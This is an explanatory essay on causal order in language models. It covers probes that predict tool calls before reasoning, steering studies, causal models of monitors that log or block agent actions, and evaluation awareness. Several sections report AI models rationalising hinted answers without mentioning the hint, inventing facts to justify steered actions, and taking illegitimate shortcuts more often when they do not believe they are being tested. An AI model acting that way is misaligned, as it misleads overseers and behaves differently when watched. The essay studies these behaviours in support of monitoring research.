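Text-diffusion models can choose a late word before an early one. According to *Just on Time* (2026), they start with a blank at every position, then predict the missing tokens and fill in some of them at each step, keeping those already filled in. No mask blocks attention to later positions. In one such model, LLaDA, every position can attend to every other, and the default method fills in tokens by the model's confidence instead of their order in the text (*Thinking Out of Order*, 2026).

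Suppose a diffusion model writes "like a rabbit" by filling in "rabbit" first, then "a" and then "like". A left-to-right model writes the same phrase in the usual order. In both cases, as soon as "rabbit" appears, someone replaces it with "owl". The results below assume that the diffusion model then follows English grammar.

| | Undisturbed | Last word replaced with "owl" |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right model | like a rabbit | like a owl |
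| Diffusion model, last word first | like a rabbit | like an owl |

In the diffusion model, the last word, "rabbit", affects the article before it. Changing the article afterwards wouldn't affect "rabbit", because the model keeps the words it has filled in. The causal order is the order in which the model fills in the words, which here is the reverse of their order in the text. Two words that the model fills in at the same step don't affect each other's selection in this way. The model predicts both from the same partly blank text, a common cause that can make them correlated.

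The order in which a model fills positions varies with the method. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) compares filling positions at random with choosing those where the model is most certain, and notes that the order determines which words later predictions can use. In practice, the order may be close to that of ordinary writing. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) found that the model DiffusionGemma had a partial tendency to work from left to right, settling about 13 to 26 tokens at a time. It had almost no preferred order for JSON, a format for structured data. The finished text doesn't record the order, so a reader who sees only "like a rabbit" can't tell whether "a" was chosen before "rabbit".

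## A decision that can be read before the written reasoning

A model that plans a rhyme chooses it a few words early. Reasoning models write far more than a few words, called written reasoning or a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. A tool call is text in a fixed format that makes another program do something, such as search the web or send an email. If a probe can predict the tool call from activations before the first reasoning token, the model may have already chosen, and the reasoning may have no effect on the choice, even though it usually reads as if the model were still deciding.

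### Three possible structures

Let S be the activations at the last token of the prompt, R the written reasoning and A the action. With the random seed fixed, there are three ways to connect them:

- **S → R → A.** The state shapes the reasoning, and the action depends only on the reasoning: R = f(S), A = g(R).
- **S → A and S → R.** The state produces both, and the reasoning is a side effect: R = f(S), A = g(S).
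- **Both routes.** The state affects the action directly and through the reasoning: R = f(S), A = g(S, R).

Ordinary runs can't distinguish these two routes, because S fixes R, so g(f(S)) is also a function of S alone, and two prompts hardly ever lead to the same long text. A transformer's architecture permits both routes, since attention at the token where the action begins reaches the prompt as well as the reasoning. How much each route contributes is still unknown.

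Two interventions would distinguish the structures. One replaces the reasoning and keeps the state, and the other changes the state and keeps the reasoning. Changing the state and letting the model write new reasoning can't distinguish them. The table shows what happens to the action if the changes are large enough to matter.

| | New reasoning, old state | New state, old reasoning | New state, model writes new reasoning |
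|---|---|---|---|
| S → R → A | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |
| S → A and S → R | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| Both routes | Can change | Can change | Can change |

### Predicting and steering tool calls

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call tests whether a model correctly chooses between calling a tool, answering directly, asking for missing information and saying that it can't help. The other combined two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with suitable tools and one with irrelevant tools.

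Their probes predicted whether the model would call a tool. Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The score dropped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early and final predictions agreed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the early probe was wrong or the decision changed during the reasoning.

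To test whether the early signal affects the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models, much as in the rhyme experiments. Their vector v was the difference in average activation before reasoning between cases with and without a tool call, and they added a multiple of it at one layer:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away from one. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the greatest strength, which was 12, or 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. Each figure comes from 100 cases that were not used to compute the vector.

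| | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, BFCL | 20% | 27% |

(Elsewhere the paper reports 45 flips instead of 49 for the first entry.) As a control, the researchers added a vector of similar size that separates true from false statements in an unrelated logic task. It flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark, so merely disturbing the model or running it again is unlikely to explain the flips.

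The reasoning often justified the new choice. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the user might want the song, that the available function was the volume control, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100.

Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered and unsteered responses. They agreed on the classification of 161 induced calls. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user wishes, and in 48 it noticed an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Of the 88 suppressed calls on which they agreed, 61 involved long hesitation or visible wavering. For example, the model had enough information to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, but deliberated at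 length about whether it also needed the state, then asked the user for more details. The judging was not blind to which response was steered, which may have influenced the labels.

These texts are consistent with all three structures. Steering may have changed the action, and the model wrote reasons to suit it, or steering may have changed the reasoning, and the model set the volume to 100 because it had just written that it should. The salon example fits the second account at least as well as the first, since the model asked for the detail it had raised as a concern in its reasoning.

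### What else the vector changed

If we treat this steering as an intervention on the state before reasoning, we can check it against the four conditions given in the first section, which come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

- M1 (no other cause of the state) fails, because the prompt still affects the state. This is harmless, as in other soft interventions.
- M2 (no side route to the action) fails. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector during both prompt processing and generation, so it also changed the activations at every reasoning token and at the token where the action begins.
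- M3 (no shared cause) holds reasonably well, because each prompt serves as its own comparison.
- M4 (other causes unchanged) fails for the same reason as M2, since the later activations are among those causes.

Because M2 fails, the experiment shows that the direction v can influence tool calls at some point in the run, but not that its early value does. Adding the vector at every token would still flip decisions if the action depended only on the activations just before it and not on the state before reasoning.

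Steering flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model wrote reasoning than when it didn't. This suggests that part of the effect passed through the text, but the difference could also arise because a longer text gives the vector more tokens to act on.

The control has a similar gap because Esakkiraja and colleagues describe adding the unrelated vector during generation, but they added the tool-call vector during prompt processing too. The strength, 12 times the average difference between the two groups, may also produce activations that no prompt would.

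Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used a much narrower intervention. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the verb determined whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. They then took the average difference in activations between the two groups and added it once, without scaling it, to one layer at the last token of the prompt. Adding this vector induced a call on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call on every held-out "write" prompt. In long telecom support conversations, the same vector induced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have answered in text and suppressed 36.7% of its calls. A random vector of the same size induced no calls and suppressed 1.5%.

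This design comes much closer to meeting M2, because the vector changes a single activation and every other change follows from that one. However, Gong and colleagues had turned written reasoning off, so the tool call began at the next token. Their result shows that a state can control the action that immediately follows it, but does not show that the same state would still control the action after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

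### Answers before reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked the same question about answers. They gave four yes-or-no tasks to five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which write reasoning when asked but have no special training for it. Probes at the last token before the reasoning scored at least 0.988 on the tasks of spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on the task of judging whether sports statements were plausible.

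On logic puzzles the range was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on these puzzles, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. We should expect both results if the models work out such answers while they write.

Steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and did so more often than steering along random vectors of the same size. At high strengths, the random vectors also flipped up to about half the answers, probably because a badly disturbed model answers more or less at random. Some flipped answers came with invented premises, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others came with true premises, but the answer did not follow from them. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

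Cox and colleagues take the second kind as evidence that the answer can bypass the reasoning. But they added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens, so it could have changed the answer directly. It also left the state that the probe had read unchanged, because that state belongs to the prompt. They acknowledge the first problem and take no position on whether they had altered an early commitment. Stopping the vector before the answer would remove its direct effect on the answer, but the early state would still be unchanged.

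They also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason. Its probe scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering along that direction had a negligible effect compared with random vectors. The probe could read the answer from the activations, but there was no sign that the direction was causal. As with the early rhyme signals that had no effect at the line break, the prompt can cause both the signal and the answer.

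### What a probe reads

A probe can also succeed by detecting the word a model is about to write rather than a decision, because the activations just before the model mentions a possible answer must contain the information for writing that word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two by looking at points where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the correct answer it would eventually give.

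In Qwen3.5-4B, on artificial puzzles with several candidates, one probe identified the next candidate mentioned with an accuracy of .966 (chance was .234). Another probe, trained on the same activations, identified the final answer with an accuracy of .221 (chance was .186). The final answer became readable shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from .182 at sixteen tokens before the answer to .393 at four tokens before and .857 at one token before.

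Han and colleagues then replaced the state before one mention with the state before another candidate's mention in the same text. The model mentioned that other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when they used the state from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. So the state affected which candidate the model mentioned next, but hardly ever the answer. They call this test exploratory because they had not decided in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as none. An earlier steering attempt had failed its own check because it changed none of 400 answers, even at the point where the model writes them.

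Han and colleagues also found a counterexample. On multiple-choice exam questions, with a different kind of probe, Qwen3-8B's final answer was much easier to read than the next option it would mention. Accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 for the next option. Even before the model had mentioned any option, accuracy for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline. The model, task, probe and positions all differed from the first experiment, and an attempt to vary them separately failed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

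This confusion probably doesn't explain the early signal for tool calls, since the model rarely starts its reasoning by writing that it will make one. It can explain the nearly perfect score at the end, where the action is the next thing the model writes. It might also explain part of the dip, if activations in the middle of a sentence mostly represent the upcoming words.

The early signal could instead reflect the request itself. In When2Call, some requests come with no tools, and a probe that detected this would predict many decisions without detecting any choice by the model. Mendi and Bent (2026) controlled for this in *Why2Speak*. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a simple classifier given only the words of the conversation. The probe's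 AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. When they trained the model to decide without reasoning, the decision was readable from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997.

Esakkiraja and colleagues report no comparison with a text-only classifier, so some of their early signal may come from the wording of the request. The late signal in *Why2Speak* came from short reconstructed contexts. On complete conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond what the text alone provided, so the signal does not always appear late.

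### Changing the reasoning itself

Editing the reasoning tests the other part of the structure. Because of the causal mask, changing a later token can't alter the state at the end of the prompt. Cox and colleagues edited the reasoning in 50 correct answers for each model and task, either replacing it with an ellipsis or altering it slightly so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it.

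On anachronisms, removing the reasoning changed only 2% to 14% of answers, depending on the model, while false reasoning changed 52% to 78%. The models could usually answer without the reasoning but often followed it when it was there. The results with false reasoning show that the text can cause the answer, although removal alone would have suggested that it was a side effect. The first and third structures therefore remain possible for these models, and their success without the reasoning favours the third.

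In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-R1 by replacing the models' reasoning with random reasoning text. R1 writes a long "thinking" part and then a shorter explanation before its answer. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic when they replaced GPT-4's reasoning or R1's explanation.

| | Original text | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 9-digit addition | 99.8% | 99.4% |
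| GPT-4, 3-digit multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 9-digit addition | 99.6% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 3-digit multiplication | 99.0% | 65.2% |

The same model can therefore depend on its reasoning for one task and not for another. Replacing only R1's thinking part changed its accuracy by 0.2 points on each task. The thinking may still have affected the answer by shaping the original explanation, which Fu and colleagues kept.

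They also classified models by structures much like the three above, with the prompt in place of S. To test for a direct route from prompt to answer, they added a misleading hint to the prompt and kept the reasoning unchanged. If the hint had no statistically significant effect, they left out the arrow from prompt to answer. But a model can ignore a bad hint and still use the question directly. GPT-4 solved 93.2% of one set of word problems when given random reasoning, so the question must have reached the answer by some route other than the original reasoning.

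Actions can depend on reasoning in the same way. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studies models that choose movements from images. Replacing the reasoning with a plausible but wrong version made the choices much worse, and the effect did not depend on the models copying phrases such as "turn right".

An edit that doesn't change the answer is weaker evidence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing or altering one reasoning step rarely affects the answer, because other steps contain the same information.

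An edit that changes the action can also mislead if the model is reacting to the editing rather than the content. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the reasoning halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model towards speaking almost every time. Keeping the first half preserved the original decision more often than filler did, by 12.6 percentage points, and this difference is better evidence that the content matters than the 27.7% figure.

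It also suggests that reasoning can influence a decision before a probe can read that decision, since the probe's score halfway through was still close to the text-only classifier's. A model might also behave differently because it suspects its reasoning has been edited. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent models detect such edits with very modest accuracy, so this effect is probably small in most cases.

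### Crossing the state and the reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* takes a step towards testing both routes together. The 2025 study added a hint from a supposed professor to some prompts and used mediation analysis to divide the hint's effect on the answer into two parts. The direct part is the change in the answer when the hint is added to the prompt but the reasoning stays as it would have been without the hint. The indirect part is the change when only the reasoning becomes what it would have been with the hint. Some of the effect came through the reasoning even when the reasoning did not mention the hint.

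The same method would work for the state before a tool call. In the "Baby Shark" case, an experimenter could add the vector once, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model write its reasoning without further steering. If the model then set the volume, two more runs would show why:

1. Keep the altered state, but supply the original reasoning. If the model still sets the volume, the state affects the action by a route other than the words.
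2. Restore the original state, but supply the new reasoning. If the model still sets the volume, the words affect the action.

The supplied text should stop before it names the action, as in Cox and colleagues' edits, so that the model can't copy it. In the first run, the activations at the reasoning tokens also depend on the altered state, even when the words are the same. To find out whether the state affects the action directly or through those activations, the experimenter would have to patch the activations as well.

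Without such a test, the early probe results show only that the signal is present before the first reasoning token, so it can't be an effect of the reasoning in that run. A probe could read the state at that point whether the state causes the tool call or merely accompanies the call's causes in the prompt. Only changing the state while leaving those other causes unchanged can distinguish the two.

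## A monitor that gives its verdict before the action

A monitor is a process that reads a system's activations, text or actions and gives a verdict on them. A developer can use a probe on a model's early activations as a monitor. If the probe reads those activations before the written reasoning starts, its verdict comes before the action it concerns. When the verdict and the action match in every run, the later action can seem to have determined the earlier verdict.

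Let S be an internal state that is 1 in runs where the system is on course for a harmful action and 0 in all others. A is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm, and B is 1 if the system takes the action. The simplest monitor only keeps a record:

A = S, B = S.

Suppose the inputs vary so that S is 1 in 2% of runs. Out of 1,000 runs, about 20 have an alarm followed by the action, and the other 980 have neither. An engineer who sees only that B = 1 can be certain that the alarm went off earlier. But if the engineer makes the program carry out the action whatever its state, the alarm still goes off in only 2% of runs:

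P(A = 1 | B = 1) = 1, but P(A = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.02.

Setting S to 1 makes both A and B equal to 1. The state S is their common cause, as air pressure is for the barometer and the storm, so the action is evidence about the earlier alarm but does not influence it. In a run with S = 0, it is still true in one sense that if the system had acted, the alarm would have gone off first. This is a backtracking counterfactual because it assumes that S, the cause of the action, would have been different too.

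### An alarm that blocks the action

Real monitors often trigger a response as well as keep a record. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, describes monitoring that triggers automated safeguards or human review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core use of monitors. According to the paper, the monitor is now commonly a second language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

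If an alarm always blocks the action, the equations become

A = S, B = S × (1 − A).

B is now 0 in every run. When S is 0, the system does not attempt the action, and when S is 1, the alarm stops it. The logs show no correlation between the alarm and the action because B never varies. But the alarm has become a cause of B, since the action goes through in 2% of runs if the engineer forces A to 0.

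A method that infers causes from independence would leave out the arrow from A to B, since this wiring violates faithfulness. Setting S alone would not reveal its influence on the action either, because S promotes the action directly and prevents it through the alarm. The two effects cancel exactly, as when switching off one gene activates its backup. To see the direct effect, the engineer has to hold A at 0 and then change S.

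The cancellation also makes a blocking monitor hard to grade. Someone who counts an alarm as correct only if the harmful action followed would call all 20 alarms false. Actual false alarms would look the same, because no harmful action would have followed them even without the block. Suppose the monitor misses one dangerous run in ten. The logs of 1,000 runs then contain 18 alarms that no harmful action followed and two harmful actions that happened without an alarm. A naive reader of these logs would conclude that the monitor is useless, although it stopped 18 of 20 harmful actions.

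Because the system is deterministic, the engineer can replay each flagged run with the same inputs and random seed, force A to 0, and see whether the action still follows. The replay must use simulated tools, so that the action has no real consequences, and they must return what the real tools would have returned. The engineer then gets an answer for each run, whereas replaying a system with uncontrolled randomness would show only how often the action follows.

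### Reading the action instead of the state

A third monitor waits until the action is complete and then reads it, so B = S and A = B. Its ordinary logs match the first monitor's because all three variables always agree. But forcing B to 1 now sets off the alarm every time, so the causal arrow runs from action to alarm.

The time of the alarm doesn't show when the monitor read the state, because a monitor can read early and report late, like the one in the last row of the table. Without intervention, B equals 1 in 2% of runs for every monitor except the one that blocks.

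| Monitor | Order in time | Set S = 1 | Set A = 0 | Set B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the state and keeps a record | S, A, B | A = 1, B = 1 | B = 1 in 2% of runs | A = 1 in 2% of runs |
| Reads the state and blocks the action | S, A, B | A = 1, B = 0 | B = 1 in 2% of runs | A = 1 in 2% of runs |
| Reads the finished action | S, B, A | A = 1, B = 1 | B = 1 in 2% of runs | A = 1 in every run |
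| Reads the state, reports after the action | S, B, A | A = 1, B = 1 | B = 1 in 2% of runs | A = 1 in 2% of runs |

The third and fourth monitors produce the same logs in the same order, and we can tell them apart only by setting B. Forcing A to 0 leaves the rate of harmful actions at 2% for three of the monitors, but raises it from 0% to 2% for the blocking monitor.

When a monitor can stop a proposed tool call, writing the call and carrying it out are separate events and need separate variables. The model writes the call, which affects whether the monitor raises an alarm, and the alarm affects whether another program carries out the call. All the arrows therefore run forward in time. They seem to run in both directions only if both events are called "the action", because the action then sets off the alarm and the alarm prevents the action.

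### Probes before and after the reasoning

In these equations the monitor reads S perfectly. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, March 2026) gives some idea of how well a real probe does. It studies motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts an answer because of a hint and then writes reasoning that defends the answer without mentioning the hint.

They gave three open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered each question once without a hint, and then once for every option with a hint in favour of that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer placed in the model's own mouth, or a tag in the prompt's formatting that marked an option as correct. They sorted nearly all the responses into three groups:

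- **Motivated:** the model switched to the hinted option.
- **Resistant:** the model kept its original answer, which was not the hinted one.
- **Aligned:** the model chose the hinted option both with and without the hint.

The labels are causal because they come from changing the hint and running the model again. The models ran at temperature 0, so apart from an occasional rounding difference, only the hint can explain a change in the answer. A single run isn't enough to assign a label, because a motivated response and an aligned one both end in the hinted option and differ only in what the model would have answered without the hint.

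Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict the labels from activations at two points, just before the first reasoning token and at the last one. For the expert and tag hints, they used a keyword search to exclude texts that mentioned the hint. They compared the probes with a text monitor, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano. The monitor received the prompt, the full reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint, and rated how likely it was that the model had followed the hint.

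The early probes, which ran before there was any reasoning to read, distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as the text monitor did. The late probes did better than the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. In one case, Qwen switched from the first option to the second because of a hint in a tag, and wrote a justification. GPT-5-nano judged that the hint had made no difference, while the probe gave a score of 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

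An early warning system has a harder task because it must also distinguish motivated cases from those in which the model will resist the hint. On this task, the early probes had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82, which is a useful signal but far from the exact match A = S.

The comparison favours the probes somewhat. They learned from thousands of labelled examples of the same kind as the test questions, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions, and a stronger model might have done better with the same texts. A probe could also score well by detecting only whether the hinted option was correct, without detecting the hint's influence. This would work if the model usually answers correctly without a hint, because agreeing with a correct hint would then mostly be labelled "aligned" and agreeing with a wrong hint "motivated". Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct and misleading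 hints differently.

A probe can also detect a hint without detecting the model's decision. In Qwen, on one benchmark with the expert hint, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle of the reasoning, then rose to 95% near the end. Accuracy near the end was high even for responses that did not follow the hint, so the model still represented the suggestion after rejecting it.

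Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features the probes read affect the answers, and whether the results extend beyond multiple-choice questions with planted hints. They suggest using the early probe as a gate that stops a run before the model uses tokens on a rationalisation. The monitor would then block runs instead of only recording its verdicts, and the stopped runs would have no final answers. The developer would have to replay some of them without the gate to check whether the monitor was still right.

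### Monitoring that has not happened yet

A monitor can also appear to influence behaviour before it has read anything. Drivers slow down at a roadside camera box before it could photograph them, and they slow down just as much if the box is empty. A working camera that nobody knows about doesn't slow them down. The driver's present belief about the camera causes the change in speed.

The same goes for a language model. Let M be whether someone reads the record of a run afterwards, and E the model's representation, during the run, of whether someone will. E depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. A developer who plans to monitor may say so in the prompt, and the plan is then a common cause of E and M, so behaviour can correlate with later monitoring. Changing E during the run might change the behaviour, but deleting the record unread would not.

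A small experiment from November 2026 comes close to changing E alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts an agent to take an illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This lowered the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. All the runs were tests whose results someone would examine, so the prompt differed but the later monitoring did not. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

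The content of the representation seems to matter more than the mere idea of being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six made the right choice less often in evaluations than in comparable real use, whereas one would expect the reverse if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised or lowered its success, depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This may also explain part of peralice's result, since the added line gives the benchmark's subject as well as its existence.

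Models now very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The news report also cites an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning after being told that they are being monitored.

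The 96% figure measures how often the thought occurred, but a model can have the thought and act just as it would have without it. Anthropic tries to measure the effect. Investigators examine a model's internal states with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. A judge can't determine this by reading the internal states. That would require comparing the same situations with the representation changed and everything else left alone, and runs without the thought now seem to be scarce, given the 96% figure.

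### A forecast announced to its subject

A verdict given before an action can also reach the system it is about. Let A now be a forecast of B that someone announces to the system before it acts, and suppose that the system always does the opposite:

B = 1 − A.

The system does 1 if the forecast is 0, and 0 if the forecast is 1. A correct forecast would need A = 1 − A, which holds only when A is 1/2, and the only options are 0 and 1. So no announced forecast is correct, even though the system is deterministic and its rule is public.

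Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such a system a counterpredictive device. Her example is a box that flashes a red light if someone feeds it the prediction "green" and a green light if the prediction is "red". A few lines of code would do the same. In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), Ismael's example is a person who hears a prediction of a voluntary act and makes a policy of acting against it.

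The box seems to conflict with determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and can calculate the whole future from them. Such an intelligence should be able to predict what the box will do, yet the box makes any prediction it receives false.

More computing power would not help. In a version that the philosopher Michael Scriven discussed in 1965, the device works out the forecast itself by simulating the forecaster, so it matters which of them calculates faster. In Ismael's version, the forecaster can have unlimited time, because the forecast has to enter the box before the light comes on. The causal order matters instead. To predict the light, the forecaster needs the box's input, which is the forecast it is trying to make. Each answer it settles on gives it a reason to switch to the other.

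A bystander who overhears "green" can write "red" on a piece of paper and be right every time, as long as the paper is kept away from the box. So the light is entirely predictable, but only by a forecast that the box doesn't receive. The outcome also depends on how the subject responds, as the next table shows for a system that would choose B = 1 if nobody announced anything.

| Subject's rule | Announce 0 | Announce 1 | Correct forecasts |
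|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast | B = 1 | B = 1 | 1 only |
| Does the opposite | B = 1 | B = 0 | None |
| Does what the forecast says | B = 0 | B = 1 | Both |

A probability forecast can remain correct after it is announced if the response to it is gradual. Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent, so that an announced chance p of winning makes the real chance 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.6 is then correct, because 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Any continuous response allows at least one correct forecast, because a continuous graph of the real chance against the announced chance, for announced chances from 0 to 1, must meet the line where the two are equal. The box allows none because its response jumps. If it flashes green whenever the announced chance of green is below one half and red otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least one half. Ismael names elections and stock markets as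 cases where published predictions change what they predict, and these responses are probably gradual more often than not.

Ismael also argues that no forecaster inside the universe can have the information Laplace's intelligence needs to make the perfect forecasts that determinism seemed to promise. However many past events a forecaster has recorded, something unrecorded could still arrive and change the result, so the record fixes the future only if we add that there is nothing else. For example, suppose the light is due in an hour. Under relativity, a flash that occurs now half a light-hour away can reach the box in time to affect it, but no signal from the flash can yet have reached a forecaster standing beside the box.

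This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it isn't needed to explain why the forecaster in the box fails. The forecaster could be in a sealed room that nothing enters, know every fact that bears on the light except its own forecast, and still fail. It would fail because every route from the past to the light passes through the forecast, which is the second half of Ismael's explanation. She compares the set-up to a closed causal loop, such as a rocket that sends a probe into its own past and launches the probe only if it has not already arrived. Unlike the rocket, the box requires no influence on the past, only a forecast based on earlier facts. Forcing the light to stay green would not change a forecast already announced.

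Under the rule in the last row of the table, B = A, a forecaster asked what answer it is about to display will be right whatever it displays. Its evidence doesn't favour one answer over another, so it is free to choose the answer whose effects it prefers. Ismael understands decisions this way, as forecasts that help to make themselves true. If the forecaster is deterministic, its earlier states still fix which answer appears, but they do so through its preferences, because accuracy doesn't rule out any answer.

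A blocking monitor follows the opposite rule when S = 1, because the equation B = S × (1 − A) reduces to B = 1 − A. An alarm prevents the action and no alarm lets it through, so neither verdict is a correct forecast. An alarm in such a run is still correct about what the system would have done without the alarm, and a replay with A forced to 0 can check that.

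## A bet on what the past was like

In a deterministic world, the state of the world long before an act determines the act, so the act is evidence about that earlier state. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* uses this fact to construct a bet. Suzie must choose between two bets, and Billy has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now.

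| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie believes that the past fixes her choice, but she doesn't know which choice it fixes, and she regards herself as free to take either bet. She also believes that nothing she does now can affect the past. Let p be her credence in P, meaning her degree of confidence that it is true. The expected values are then

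Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1,

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, but two of the four results in the table can't happen. Whenever Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she gains $1.

The calculation above follows causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that, taken as evidence, makes good outcomes most likely. It uses the probability of P given each act, which is 0 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, so it favours Bet 2. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

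Ahmed also gives a more exact version of P that doesn't mention causes. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

### The past, the laws and the act

To compare her options, Suzie has to imagine doing something she won't do. Under determinism, the past and the laws jointly entail her actual choice. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), we therefore can't keep both fixed and vary the act. Yet Suzie can't affect either one, so it seems that she should imagine both staying the same.

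Let the past state be a single bit, s, and let the law be that Suzie raises her hand if s = 0 and lowers it if s = 1. P is then true exactly when s = 1. Suppose s is in fact 1, so she lowers her hand and wins $1. What she would have won by raising it depends on what we hold fixed.

| | s | Law | P | Result of raising her hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the past | 1 | Broken once | True | +$10 |
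| Keep the law | 0 | Unbroken | False | −$1 |

On David Lewis's account, the closest possible situation in which Suzie raises her hand matches the actual world until shortly before she does so. Then a small miracle happens, such as a neuron firing in violation of the actual laws, and everything afterwards obeys those laws again. Causal decision theorists usually adopt this account, and when they do, their theory favours Bet 1.

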